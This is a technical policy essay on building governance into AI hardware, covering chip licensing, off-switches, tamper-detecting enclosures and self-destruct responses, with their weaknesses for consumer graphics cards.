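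A simpler approach is to limit all AI performance, as Nvidia did more recently for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* reports that the RTX 5090D had the same specifications as the RTX 5090, except that Nvidia cut its AI performance from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations a second. The card doesn't need to recognize anything to apply such a limit, but it slows permitted and forbidden models equally. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a forum user's report that the card also restricted its performance three seconds after detecting AI inference or mining. Nobody has confirmed this, and the same user found that generative AI was apparently unaffected.

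### Open weights on governed hardware

Despite these problems, Gomes argues that rules built into hardware could make open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, safer than restricting their release would. Gomes compares model weights with encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. Gomes also argues that limits on release would push people toward unmonitored channels and foreign providers, and would deprive poorer countries of models they can't afford to train. Safeguards inside a model can be undermined too, and Gomes cites an experiment that did this by fine-tuning on ten examples for less than $0.20. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, so Gomes concludes that rules are more likely to hold in hardware.

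Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computation. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on attested hardware, so that nobody could duplicate them without permission. Chips would also check in periodically and lose some of their capability if they failed to do so. Gomes stresses that these rules would make AI work visible without limiting what people may build.

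The rules fit open-weight models poorly. Fine-tuning that costs 20 cents would fall far below any practical reporting threshold, so the chip would not record the attack that Gomes uses to show that software safeguards are inadequate. Registering copies makes sense only if the developer releases the model in encrypted form, since nobody can register every copy of a public file. Periodic check-ins are more realistic, but they show only that a card is in contact with the authority, unless the card can also reliably report what it has been running.

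Gomes acknowledges that existing cards are another problem, but argues that covering new chips would be enough to shrink the ungoverned share over time, and points out that governments took many years to phase out leaded gasoline and ozone-damaging chemicals. The argument is reasonable for data centers, which replace their accelerators to keep up with larger models. A home user has less need to upgrade, because an RTX 5090 that can run a public model today will be able to run it for as long as the card works.

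Gomes also takes the political objections seriously. A government could use the same controls to watch legitimate research, favor certain companies or cut off its opponents, and even allied countries might avoid chips that someone else could switch off. Gomes would therefore require several parties to approve any enforcement action, record every action in logs open to independent audit, make the rules expire unless renewed, and give civil society groups a formal role in oversight. Petrie and Aarne describe how a chip could apply the first safeguard to changes in its rules, by accepting an update only with valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties. A high *k* protects owners against abuse by one government, but it slows down every legitimate change, including adding a newly released model to a ban list.

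## Operating licenses and off-switches

An operating license avoids the problem of recognizing models, because the card checks only whether an authority has allowed it to run. When the permission expires, the card stops. A basic license therefore controls who can use a card, but not which models they run on it. The authority could refuse to renew the license of someone who ran a forbidden model, but it would have to find out about the model some other way.

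Licenses would also give owners a reason to install firmware updates. CNAS proposed a security module that lets a chip operate only if its firmware and license are both up to date. An owner could then not keep old firmware indefinitely to exploit a known flaw, unless the flaw let them skip the license check.

### The license cycle

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a cycle that starts when the chip generates a nonce, *n*. The owner sends it to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce together with a usage allowance, *A*, which sets how much work the chip may do:

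*license* = Sign(*authority's private key*, H(*n* ‖ *A*)).

The owner loads the license onto the chip, which checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it generated. The chip then adds *A* to its remaining allowance and discards the nonce so that the license can't be reused. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the chip stops until it gets another license, so the shutdown is reversible, unlike destruction. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection, and the owner can carry both messages on a USB stick.

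The chip stops by default unless it has a license, because a remote "off" signal would be unreliable. An owner could block that signal by disconnecting or shielding the chip, whereas blocking licenses would only make the chip stop.

The chip needs a good source of random numbers, because an owner could reuse an old license if its nonce repeated. Petrie suggests a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with slightly unpredictable timing, which can be built with as few as 70 transistors. Even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵.

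The chip also needs a meter. O'Gara and colleagues list things it could count, including arithmetic operations, memory traffic, energy and elapsed time. GPUs already count many of these for programmers, but users can reset those counters, and licensing would need one they can't reset. Measuring elapsed time requires a battery to keep the clock running while the card is unplugged. The owner might also try to slow the clock by changing the temperature or power supply.

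To keep the allowance when the card is off, the chip must store it in memory that nobody can return to an earlier state. Otherwise the owner could copy the memory just after loading a license, use up the allowance and write the copy back. A signature would not prevent this, because the old copy is genuine. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the allowance at intervals, such as once an hour, because frequent writing wears out flash memory. A capacitor would hold enough charge to save it once more if the power failed.

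Petrie's 2025 design avoids the storage problem by setting the allowance to zero whenever the chip powers on. That suits a data center, where chips stay on for long periods, but the owner of a gaming card would need a new license every time they turned on the computer.

### A version for existing chips

An earlier design, which the manufacturer would deliver as a firmware update, relies on security hardware that many chips already have. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The chip would need secure boot, rollback protection and a little secure memory, and Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has all three. Gaming cards since at least the RTX 30 generation also have signed firmware and version fuses.

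This version uses numbered licenses instead of nonces. Each license names one chip and grants it a number of clock cycles. The chip accepts a license only if its signature is valid, its device ID matches the chip's own, and its number is higher than any the chip has used. The chip records the new number before adding the cycles, so an owner can't use a license twice or share it between chips, but the authority can issue several in advance.

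Petrie would record used licenses in spare fuses, which the owner can't reset, but guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them. Larger allowances would make the fuses last longer in a data center but would not help much at home, because this version also loses any unused allowance when the power goes off. If each license used one fuse, a card with 100 spare fuses that started once a day would run out after 100 days and could never accept another license. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggests requesting a new authorization at every start, which again requires contact with the authority.

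Owners of existing cards would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of future chip purchases, and using attestation to confirm that the version fuses have advanced. A company that buys thousands of accelerators would take these conditions seriously, but a gamer whose card is out of warranty could ignore them.

In a critique of the CNAS and RAND proposals, Rohlf (2024) argued that one memory-safety bug in the firmware check could allow a class break, an attack that works on every device with the same flaw. A good design would force the attacker to repeat the work for each device. Rohlf added that licensing provides no protection if equally capable chips without it remain available. Millions of gaming cards without licensing are already in people's homes.

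### Thousands of independent checks

The 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of small "security blocks" spread through the chip. Each block generates its own nonce, checks its own license and controls a small circuit the chip needs. One block might route data, sending each packet left or right according to the first bit of its address. Without a license, it doesn't pass the data on and the calculation fails. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

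Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / (80 × 10⁹) = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Nvidia's white paper gives 92.2 billion transistors for GB202, the die in the RTX 5090, so the blocks would make up about 0.43% of its transistors. On a cheaper card with a die of 20 billion transistors, the same number of blocks would take up 2%, or the designer could keep to 0.5% with 2,500 blocks. Area is therefore a minor concern, even on cheap cards. But engineers would have to fit the blocks among circuits with tight timing, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate card from working. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

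Petrie considers these attacks on the chip:

| Attack | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Reusing a license | A new random nonce each time, or a counter in memory that can only go up |
| Running work on circuits that no block controls | Audit the layout so that every path passes through several blocks |
| Using a voltage change or laser to skip a check | Thousands of separate checks at random times, with detectors that reset the allowance |
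| Rewiring the chip with an ion beam | Thousands of precise edits per chip, each close to circuits that the attacker needs intact |
| Extracting a secret key | Store only public keys on the chip |
| Adding a backdoor during design or manufacture | Audit the design, then take apart and image a sample of finished chips |
| Breaking the cryptography | Mix several algorithms, and include some blocks that use no cryptography |

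These defenses work best against attacks that must be repeated on every chip. Petrie mainly aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, and takes a secret project costing $1 billion as the typical attacker. Thousands of blocks don't help if their shared design contains a mistake, because every block will have it. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip.

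One drawback of storing no secrets is that a random nonce doesn't show which card it came from. The owner of a banned card could submit its nonces under the name of a permitted card. The authority could limit how many licenses it issued, but couldn't be sure which cards used them. One of Petrie's variants builds the nonce from a block's ID and a counter, which would solve this if the authority kept a register of IDs.

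The variant without cryptography would suit a gaming card poorly. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and a license consists of 50 of those bits, which the nonce selects. Petrie calculates that about 100 licenses over five years would reveal at most half the secret. A card that needed a new license every day would reach that limit in just over three months.

### Licensing individual jobs

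Petrie suggests that later versions could license only specific models or workloads. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a system that licenses individual jobs on an FPGA, a chip with circuits that are reconfigurable after manufacture. A hardware gate sits between the processor and a small AI accelerator. A separate authority encrypts each approved job along with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job and marks it as used before starting it. In tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or sent twice. It added about ten microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to each 210-job pass through the model.

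The delay is acceptable, but the gate does not identify the model. A job specifies the memory address of the weights, and the owner could put different weights there. El-Hadedy leaves the protection of that data to other mechanisms and excludes physical attacks. A reset also clears the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so the design relies on trusted control of resets, but the owner of a home computer controls the power switch.

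### Slowing the card instead of stopping it

Some commercial products already tie a chip's performance to a license. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which unlocks some chip functions for customers who pay. NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide* covers software that businesses use to run graphics on virtual machines. An unlicensed virtual machine starts at full speed, and the software reduces its performance after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours. The timer starts when the machine boots, so a restart would apparently bring back full speed. This leniency is reasonable for customers who mostly intend to pay, but a chip designed to enforce a license against its owner's wishes would have to start with no allowance for unlicensed use, as in Petrie's designs.

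In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and colleagues proposed throttling circuits that could slow down AI programs on a card with an expired license but still let it run other programs. The circuits could shrink the GPU's shared cache, slow its responses, limit how much data it sends, or limit how many accesses the small memory in each streaming multiprocessor can handle at once. The researchers timed three of these restrictions, and the slowest took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond.

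They also tried the restrictions on six other programs, including scientific and graphics workloads. These generally slowed far less than the language-model calculations, but a physics simulation also slowed substantially when they restricted the memory in the multiprocessors. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything. The effect on a gaming card is unknown, because none of the six programs was a game and Ma, Forzani and colleagues have only simulated the circuits.

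Throttling might do little to stop someone using a model at home. With the 80% cut in text generation, a model that normally produced 50 words a second would still produce 10, which is faster than most people read. Under the RAND scheme, which cuts performance to 1%, it would produce one word every two seconds. The milder limit makes more sense when a license may have expired through no fault of the owner.

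### A card that is offline for months

A license has to last long enough for honest owners who are offline, but a long license also lets a banned owner keep using the GPU. Petrie gives an example license of 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 2.4 GHz, about an RTX 5090's top rated speed, it would last 4.8 days of continuous use, or 39 days at three hours a day. A license that lasts six months at three hours a day would need about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles, which someone running AI around the clock would use up in about 23 days.

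Counting cycles suits a home card better than setting an expiry date, which could pass while the card was in a drawer. But it lets owners stockpile licenses in case the authority later stops issuing them. Petrie suggests requiring the chip to attest that it has used its earlier licenses before it receives more. An owner who will be offline for months needs a stockpile, so the authority would have to allow some stockpiling. The card would also need to keep its remaining allowance when switched off, which neither of Petrie's designs does.

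Lost renewals are a smaller problem. If a nonce-based license is lost, the authority can send it again, since the chip will accept only one copy. Numbered licenses are easier to waste, because an owner who loads number 8 before number 7 can never use number 7.

A failure of the licensing service would be much more disruptive. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices in emergencies. A data center could arrange these backups, but millions of households could not. If 100 million cards had 30-day licenses with evenly spread expiry dates, a three-day outage would stop about 10 million of them. If every card needed a new license at each start-up, the same outage would stop every card that someone turned on during it.

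According to NVIDIA, one well-equipped license server can handle up to 150,000 clients, so fewer than 700 could cover 100 million cards. The embedded design would need much more capacity because every block requires its own signature. With 10,000 blocks per card and one renewal a day, the service would have to sign about 12 million licenses a second for the same 100 million cards.

The service might also close permanently, for example if the manufacturer went bankrupt. Cards that keep their allowance when switched off could receive a final, practically unlimited license. Cards with the embedded design would lose that license the next time the owner switched off the computer, so someone else would have to take over the signing key or the manufacturer would have to publish it. Publishing the key would end the restrictions on every card that used it.

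### Theft and misuse of the signing key

Anyone who steals the authority's private key can license any card that trusts the authority. The 10,000 blocks would not help, because all of them would accept the thief's signatures. If the thief published the key, hobbyists could unlock their own cards with a simple program. In the firmware version, the manufacturer could replace the matching public key with an update, if owners installed it. In the embedded version, the public key is part of the circuitry, so nobody can change it on cards already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage.

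An attacker might instead try to destroy the key. If no copy survived, every card that depended on it would eventually stop working permanently. Backups reduce this risk but give thieves more copies to target. Dividing the authority to issue licenses among several parties helps with both problems. If any three of five parties can issue a license together, a thief must steal three keys, and licensing can continue after two are lost.

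The rightful holder of the key could also misuse it by refusing licenses to political opponents or to a whole country. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept a system that gave someone else this much power over their chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that central control would attract attackers even if the authority behaved well. The same concern has come up in the US dispute over kill switches and Representative Bill Foster's planned licensing bill. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that gaming GPUs could be exempt.

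Requiring more signatures protects against theft but makes it easier to block renewals. If three of five parties must sign, three would have to refuse before the cards stopped, but if all five must sign, any one of them could stop every card.

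## Detecting that a card has been opened

License checks, private keys and checking processors are secure only while the owner can't reach their circuits. Some makers of other secure devices protect such circuits with seals that an inspector examines later. Others use sensors that continuously monitor the enclosure and trigger a response, usually erasing the keys. A third method derives the key from the physical structure of the enclosure.

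### Seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency seals nuclear material with objects whose random patterns are hard to copy, such as metal caps with scratches and blobs of solder, or randomly cut optical fibers. Staff record the pattern precisely when they fit the seal, and later take the seal to a laboratory to check whether the pattern has changed (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022, *Can't Touch This*).

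Such a seal needs no battery, and a faulty one can't disable the device. But it has no effect until somebody examines it, perhaps months after the intrusion. Petrie and Aarne write that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators unnoticed, especially under round-the-clock cameras.

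A home has no cameras or inspectors, but the IAEA has electronic seals that can be read remotely. In these seals, a small unit checks a cable for tampering. An attacker could open the unit, so it has its own conductive mesh, like those in bank equipment.

### Conductive meshes

A mesh is a winding pattern of fine conductive tracks that covers the enclosure. A circuit inside checks the tracks for breaks, short circuits and changes in resistance. Drilling through the enclosure cuts a track, and the circuit can respond within milliseconds. The circuit has to run all the time, so it needs a battery whenever the device is unplugged.

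The width of the tracks limits how small a hole the mesh can reliably detect. If tracks of width *w* have gaps of the same width between them, a hole 3*w* wide is certain to cut one, so a mesh with 0.1 mm tracks detects any hole at least 0.3 mm wide. In a June 2026 talk, *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, the researcher jaseg reported on about 30 devices with meshes, most of which had features of 0.5 mm or larger. With 0.5 mm tracks, a hole must be at least 1.5 mm wide for the mesh to be certain to detect it.

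An attacker can push a needle through a gap, go around the mesh where the lid meets the circuit board, or disable the monitoring circuit. Another method is to expose some tracks and connect them with wire, so that current bypasses the section the attacker wants to remove. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that bypassing a 5 mm square in a 100 mm square mesh changes its resistance by only about

(5 × 5) / (100 × 100) = 0.25%.

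The resistance of copper changes by about 0.4% per degree Celsius. A graphics card heats up by tens of degrees in ordinary use, which could easily hide a small change in resistance caused by opening the card.

Measuring how a mesh reflects electrical pulses gives much more detail than measuring its resistance. Götte and Scheuermann's later paper, *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (2025), describes a circuit that sends a sharp pulse into the mesh and times the reflections to within 200 trillionths of a second. The parts cost less than 10 euros, and the mesh can be an ordinary printed circuit board. The circuit detected every attack in their tests, including soldering onto the tracks and touching them with a measuring probe.

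Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) adds that the circuit was sensitive enough to detect temperature changes and tell copies of the same mesh apart. The circuit erases data only after several readings differ significantly from the stored pattern, so that one odd reading doesn't trigger it. A very skilled attacker with custom tools, such as a non-conductive drill bit, might still get through.

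Secure devices usually combine a mesh with other sensors. A light sensor detects an open lid, and a voltage sensor detects attempts to disturb the chip through its power supply. A temperature sensor detects attempts to freeze the memory, which makes it keep its contents for longer after losing power.

### What existing security modules achieve

Banks and cloud companies keep important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), small computers built to resist physical attack. IBM's 4767 is an HSM on a PCIe card, which makes it the closest existing product to a tamper-responsive graphics card.

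The main benchmark for these devices is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard with four levels. At level 3 and above, a device must detect physical attacks and erase its keys in response. Level 4 also requires protection against induced faults, a safe response to abnormal voltage or temperature, and an envelope that detects penetration from any direction.

A rating is an imperfect guide to how an enclosure is built. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, compares an IBM module with HP's Atalla module under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. The IBM module had a four-layer mesh embedded in hard resin, with at most 0.3 mm between tracks on the most sensitive layer. The HP module had a single loop of track 1 mm wide, and contacts that opened if someone pried the covers apart. HP still had certificates at both level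 3 and level 4, and the only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating in April 2025, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although somebody broke an older IBM model. When they wrote *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues also knew of no successful real-world attack on a current HSM, but they cited researchers who used a needle to get past the protection of two payment terminals and extract card details and PINs.

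This record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and few outsiders test them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited. Certifiers don't expect an enclosure to be impenetrable. In some schemes, they score the effort needed for a complete attack, and making a hole in the enclosure isn't enough to count as one.

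HSMs also get careful treatment that a gaming card would not. The factory switches on the monitoring circuit, and a battery keeps it running throughout delivery. If the battery runs out, the module loses its keys. Because heat, cold and vibration could set off the circuit, suppliers typically use priority shipping and insulated boxes with gel packs. The IBM 4765 is specified to operate only between 10 and 35 °C.

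### Sensing with radio waves

Radio can monitor a whole computer for tampering without a mesh. A transmitter inside a metal case produces a complicated pattern of echoes, which changes if someone opens the case or inserts an object. Staat and colleagues put two antennas in a working server and measured this pattern at frequencies from 2 to 9 GHz. For ten days, a robot inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep at 117 positions while the server's workload varied.

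They set the alarm threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during the test, and still detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, they detected it at 90 to 108. They had left out about 50 other positions that the needle could reach, nearly all because the antennas covered them poorly. A product would need more antennas or have to accept those gaps.

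One reading took 250 milliseconds with laboratory equipment and 700 milliseconds with the cheap chips. The system averaged ten readings, so an alarm could take several seconds unless engineers made the measurement faster. The system also needs a battery and has to treat any loss of power as tampering, because an attacker could have altered the system while it was off.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that tested tamper detection on a desktop computer with fans and expansion cards. The system detected a 0.3 mm needle, inserted 20 mm deep, at all 250 positions, again with the threshold set to give no false alarms. But it used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, which might break rules on who may transmit at which frequencies. With only 20 MHz, it missed 77.2% of the insertions.

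They also identified a weakness that would be worse on a mass-produced card. An attacker could practice on an identical device, learn how the needle changes the echoes, and transmit a signal that hides the change. To prevent this, they added a panel of 64 small reflectors that the system can switch individually. Switching them randomly makes the echoes unpredictable to the attacker, and choosing their settings well can reduce the number of needle insertions the system misses.

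The shape of a graphics card is poorly suited to radio sensing. Staat and colleagues note that the method works badly within about a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall, which is 3.7 cm at 2 GHz and 0.8 cm at 9 GHz. Large gaming cards are typically 4 to 7 cm thick and mostly full of metal cooling fins, so much of the interior could be a blind spot. Higher frequencies would shrink the blind spot. An attacker might also use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which neither group tested.

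### A spinning mesh

Götte and Scheuermann propose spinning a coarse mesh around the protected computer to make the mesh harder to attack. A sensor on the mesh measures the outward force and raises an alarm if the rotation slows. At 1,000 revolutions a minute, the force 10 cm from the axis is more than 100 times gravity, so nobody could work on the mesh while turning with it. A robot would have to match the mesh's speed to within 0.05 revolutions a minute to stay over the same 5 mm square for ten seconds.

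The prototype spun its mesh at more than 1,000 revolutions a minute, and its motion sensor tracked the speed well. It had room for one or two Raspberry Pi computers, each about the size of a credit card. The experiments tested rotation, power supply and communication, but did not include attempts to drill through the mesh. The most obvious weak spot is the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly and an attacker might insert a tool.

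This design is unusually good for cooling because the mesh only has to pass over each point once per turn, so it can have wide gaps for air. It could even serve as the fan. But the mesh must never stop turning, and the motor might use 10 watts. A large laptop battery would run it for about ten hours, which rules the design out for a card that spends weeks in a warehouse or on a shop shelf.

### Enclosures that supply the key

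An enclosure PUF avoids the battery by making the device's key depend on the enclosure. Immler and colleagues built one from a flexible printed circuit with two layers of 16 electrodes, which cross at 256 places. Each crossing stores a slightly different amount of charge because the factory can't make the electrodes identical. The circuit underneath compares neighboring crossings to get 128 values and derives a key from them.

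In the factory, the device encrypts its sensitive data with this key and then discards the key. Each time it starts, the device checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits, measures them again and reconstructs the key. If someone has drilled through the cover, the measurements change and the data stays encrypted. While the device is on, the same electrodes act as an ordinary tamper sensor.

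Immler and colleagues made 115 covers and drilled into several of them. A 0.3 mm hole cut at least one electrode in each layer. This changed at least 23 of the 128 values, each worth about 3.46 bits of the key, so the hole destroyed

23 × 3.46 ≈ 80 bits.

An attacker who knew everything else would still have about 2⁸⁰ possibilities to try. A 0.2 mm hole would always cut an electrode, but a 0.1 mm hole might miss, depending on its position. Holes that small are not very useful, because thin drills are short. A 0.3 mm drill reaches about 4.5 mm, and the circuit board was 7.4 mm below the surface of the cover.

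These tests support the claim that someone who drills into the cover will lose the key. They are less informative about covers that nobody has attacked. The values were highly repeatable when each measurement was sorted into one of 16 ranges. Using 32 ranges gave more key material, but noise pushed more values into the wrong range. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma, because the enclosure has to be sensitive to attacks but tolerate normal changes in its environment. A few covers also gave unusual readings, probably because bending had made tiny cracks in the copper. Years of heating and cooling might cause similar cracks on a graphics card.

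Deriving the key may take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, so the PUF alone is too slow to stop an attack on a running device. Like any PUF key, this one is also exposed while the device uses it.

Losing the key matters only if the graphics card needs it, and an owner who works offline can do without the key that signs attestation reports. The manufacturer could encrypt the card's firmware with the PUF key so that an opened card would not start. However, Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained a single unencrypted copy, perhaps from an employee, could use it to unlock many cards. The attacker would also have to get each card to accept that copy. Settings tuned for each chip would be harder to replace, unless the tuning procedure also leaked.

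### Heat, dust and years in a drawer

An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat that has to cross the enclosure. For a steady flow of heat,

*temperature difference* = *power* × *thermal resistance*.

Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a good processor cooler has a thermal resistance of 0.1 °C per watt, while a 5 cm square of heat-conducting resin, 5 mm thick, has 2 °C per watt. At 575 watts, the cooler would keep the chip about 58 °C above the surrounding air. The resin alone would need a temperature difference of 1,150 °C to carry the same heat, so the chip would have to shut down long before reaching full power. If the chip could be at most 60 °C hotter than the air, the resin could carry only 30 watts.

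A much thinner mesh might go between the chip and its cooler. The cover built by Immler and colleagues is only 0.24 mm thick, but just over half of that is plastic and adhesive. If those layers conduct heat about as well as typical plastics (0.2 watts per meter per degree), a 5 cm square would make the chip about 0.26 °C hotter per watt, or roughly 150 °C hotter at 575 watts. Petrie and Aarne say that a boundary there would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well.

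The alternative is to put the cooler inside the boundary and let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam. The foam blocks any straight path for a tool, and a radio sensor could check its exact shape. They also suggest a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary. Foam would gradually clog with household dust, and an owner who cleaned it might set off the alarm. The liquid loop avoids that problem but would be expensive for a home computer.

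A graphics card also needs connectors for the PCIe slot, power and monitors. HSM makers bring wires in along winding paths between layers of mesh, so that a needle can't follow them. This routing is harder for a card that draws nearly 50 amps at 12 volts and exchanges data with the computer at very high speed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both cooling and fast connections through the enclosure as unsolved.

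Graphics cards also get rougher treatment than HSMs. They travel in unheated trucks, sit in warehouses and are resold, and people replace their fans and thermal paste. A spinning-mesh HSM could enter a repair mode when a trusted technician presented a signed code, but each repair shop that held such codes would give attackers another place to steal one.

Designs with batteries are the hardest to store for long periods. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that the monitoring circuit in the spinning mesh would draw about 0.1 milliamps, not counting its transmitter. Over ten years it would use nearly 9 amp-hours, the capacity of about six CR123A camera batteries. Smaller batteries would have to be replaceable, and a card forgotten in a drawer would lose its keys when they ran out. An enclosure PUF protects the device while the power is off, as O'Gara and colleagues note, so it suits occasional use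 much better.

### Chip, board or whole card

The boundary could surround the GPU package, the circuit board or the entire card.

| Boundary | What it protects | Cooling | Repairs outside the boundary | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU package | The GPU only | Heat has to cross a very thin boundary | Fans, cooler, memory and power circuits | Traffic to the memory chips stays exposed |
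| Circuit board | GPU, memory and power circuits | Heat has to cross the boundary, or liquid has to pass through it | Fans and any outer cooler | A large mesh with many connectors |
| Whole card | Everything, including cooler and fans | Air or liquid has to pass through | Almost none | Openings, dust and radio blind spots |

flexHEG's enclosure would also contain the GPU's memory, so on a GeForce card it would have to cover at least the whole circuit board. The GPU package seems more practical for gaming cards if the GPU also encrypts its memory traffic, as the RTX PRO 6000 does. Owners could still clean and repair the cooler, and an attacker would probably need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to alter the chip.

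The top of the chip would still be vulnerable. In most large GPUs, the wiring faces the circuit board and the bare back of the silicon faces the cooler, so a mesh in the wiring layers would not stop someone who removed the cooler and worked from the back. Staat and colleagues cite researchers who defeated tamper detection on other chips by probing them from the back. A package-level boundary would stop most hobbyists but not a well-equipped laboratory.

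### False alarms

An alarm rate that seems negligible for one card can affect many people. Suppose manufacturers sell ten million protected cards, and each has one false alarm per 100,000 years of use. The expected number each year is

10,000,000 × 1 / 100,000 = 100.

A hundred honest owners a year would lose their keys or, if the response were destructive, their cards.

Even this rate would be hard to achieve. A sensor that took a reading every 250 milliseconds would take about 126 million a year. To average one false alarm in 100,000 years, it could give a false alarm on only one in about 13 trillion readings. Requiring several bad readings in a row before raising an alarm helps greatly if the errors are independent. If one reading in 100,000 is wrong, three in a row will all be wrong only once in 10¹⁵ times. But a hot room or a loose screw could affect every reading for hours, and then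 requiring several bad readings would help very little.

To be 95% confident before sale that the false-alarm rate was no higher than one in 100,000 card-years, a manufacturer would also need about 300,000 card-years of testing without a false alarm, such as 100,000 cards running for three years. The server in the radio experiment ran for ten days. It had no false alarms because the researchers chose the alarm threshold from the same measurements, so the result doesn't predict how often the system would give false alarms in people's homes.

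Aging and storage could easily cause more losses than sensor errors. If the batteries in 1% of the ten million cards died in a given year, 100,000 owners would lose their keys, a thousand times as many as in the example.

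## Self-destruction: erasing keys, blowing fuses, breaking the chip

When a sensor detects tampering, the mildest response is to erase the card's keys, which leaves the chip working. The card could also blow fuses inside the chip, apply a damaging voltage, or break the chip with heat or force. The table's energy and timing figures for fuses and voltage are rough estimates.

| Response | Energy and parts | Adding it to existing cards | Speed | What an attacker could still recover |
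|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing keys | Almost no energy; a small circuit and a battery | Possible if the keys are in erasable memory | Under a millisecond | A chip that still computes, and its circuit design |
| Blowing fuses or antifuses | About a joule for a million; special circuits throughout the chip | Needs a new chip design | Milliseconds to seconds | The circuit design, and any data the chip did not erase first |
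| Applying excess voltage | A charged capacitor near the chip | Possible | About a millisecond | Possibly keys in fuses and data in separate memory chips |
| Using heat or force | A reactive material or explosive, and a small electrical trigger | Possible | Under a millisecond to tens of seconds | Anything from dust to an intact chip |

The right choice depends on what the card has to protect. Petrie and Aarne would delete all data and keys to keep secrets from an attacker. If the goal is to enforce rules on an accelerator's future use, they would permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker could remove the checks that enforce them.

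### Erasing keys

Erasing a key, which engineers call zeroization, is easy if the key is in ordinary memory, which is partly why hardware security modules use battery-powered memory. GPU keys can be harder to erase. The H100's identity key, for example, is in fuses, which can't be reset. The chip could overwrite a 256-bit key by blowing every fuse that is still at 0, about 128 of them on average, but a laboratory might be able to tell the newly blown fuses from the old ones.

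An SRAM PUF has no stored key to delete, because it derives the key from a start-up pattern that returns whenever the power comes on. In February 2024, an engineer at the chip company Marvell, who was also a doctoral student at the University of Vermont, presented a circuit that overstresses the PUF's cells until their pattern changes permanently. According to Marvell's *Self-Destructing Encryption Keys and Static and Dynamic Entropy in One Chip*, the keys self-destruct if someone compromises them or the chip.

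A second design lets the user cancel the old key and generate a new one on the same chip, which would be a gentler response to a false alarm. But the manufacturer would have to certify the new key, and it could not easily tell whether the alarm was false or the owner had opened the card.

If the card holds a secret model, the weights also have to go. Overwriting all 32 GB of an RTX 5090's memory at full speed would take

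32 / 1,792 ≈ 0.018 seconds,

but only while the GPU has power. If an attacker cuts the power first, the memory chips keep their contents for a short time. *CODIC* (2021) proposes a small change to memory chips that makes them destroy their own contents whenever they power on, so an attacker could not move them to another machine and read them. Keeping the voltage low would not avoid this, because the circuit responds to any rise from zero. A card that encrypts its memory, like the RTX PRO 6000, has an easier task, since erasing the memory key makes all the data unreadable at once.

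Erasing the attestation key also stops the card from signing reports, which matters little to an owner who works offline. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal so that someone can investigate if it stops, but nobody would be available to investigate a home card.

### Using a card that has lost its keys

After its keys are erased, a GPU can still run any model, unless the GPU needs the erased data to work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting a key that the GPU needs to start, as some commercial hardware security modules do. For early flexHEG systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest a makeshift version in which the device wipes its memory and, optionally, its boot ROM. Wiping the boot ROM requires the start-up code to be in rewritable memory, so an attacker with a copy of the code and a way to write it back could undo the damage.

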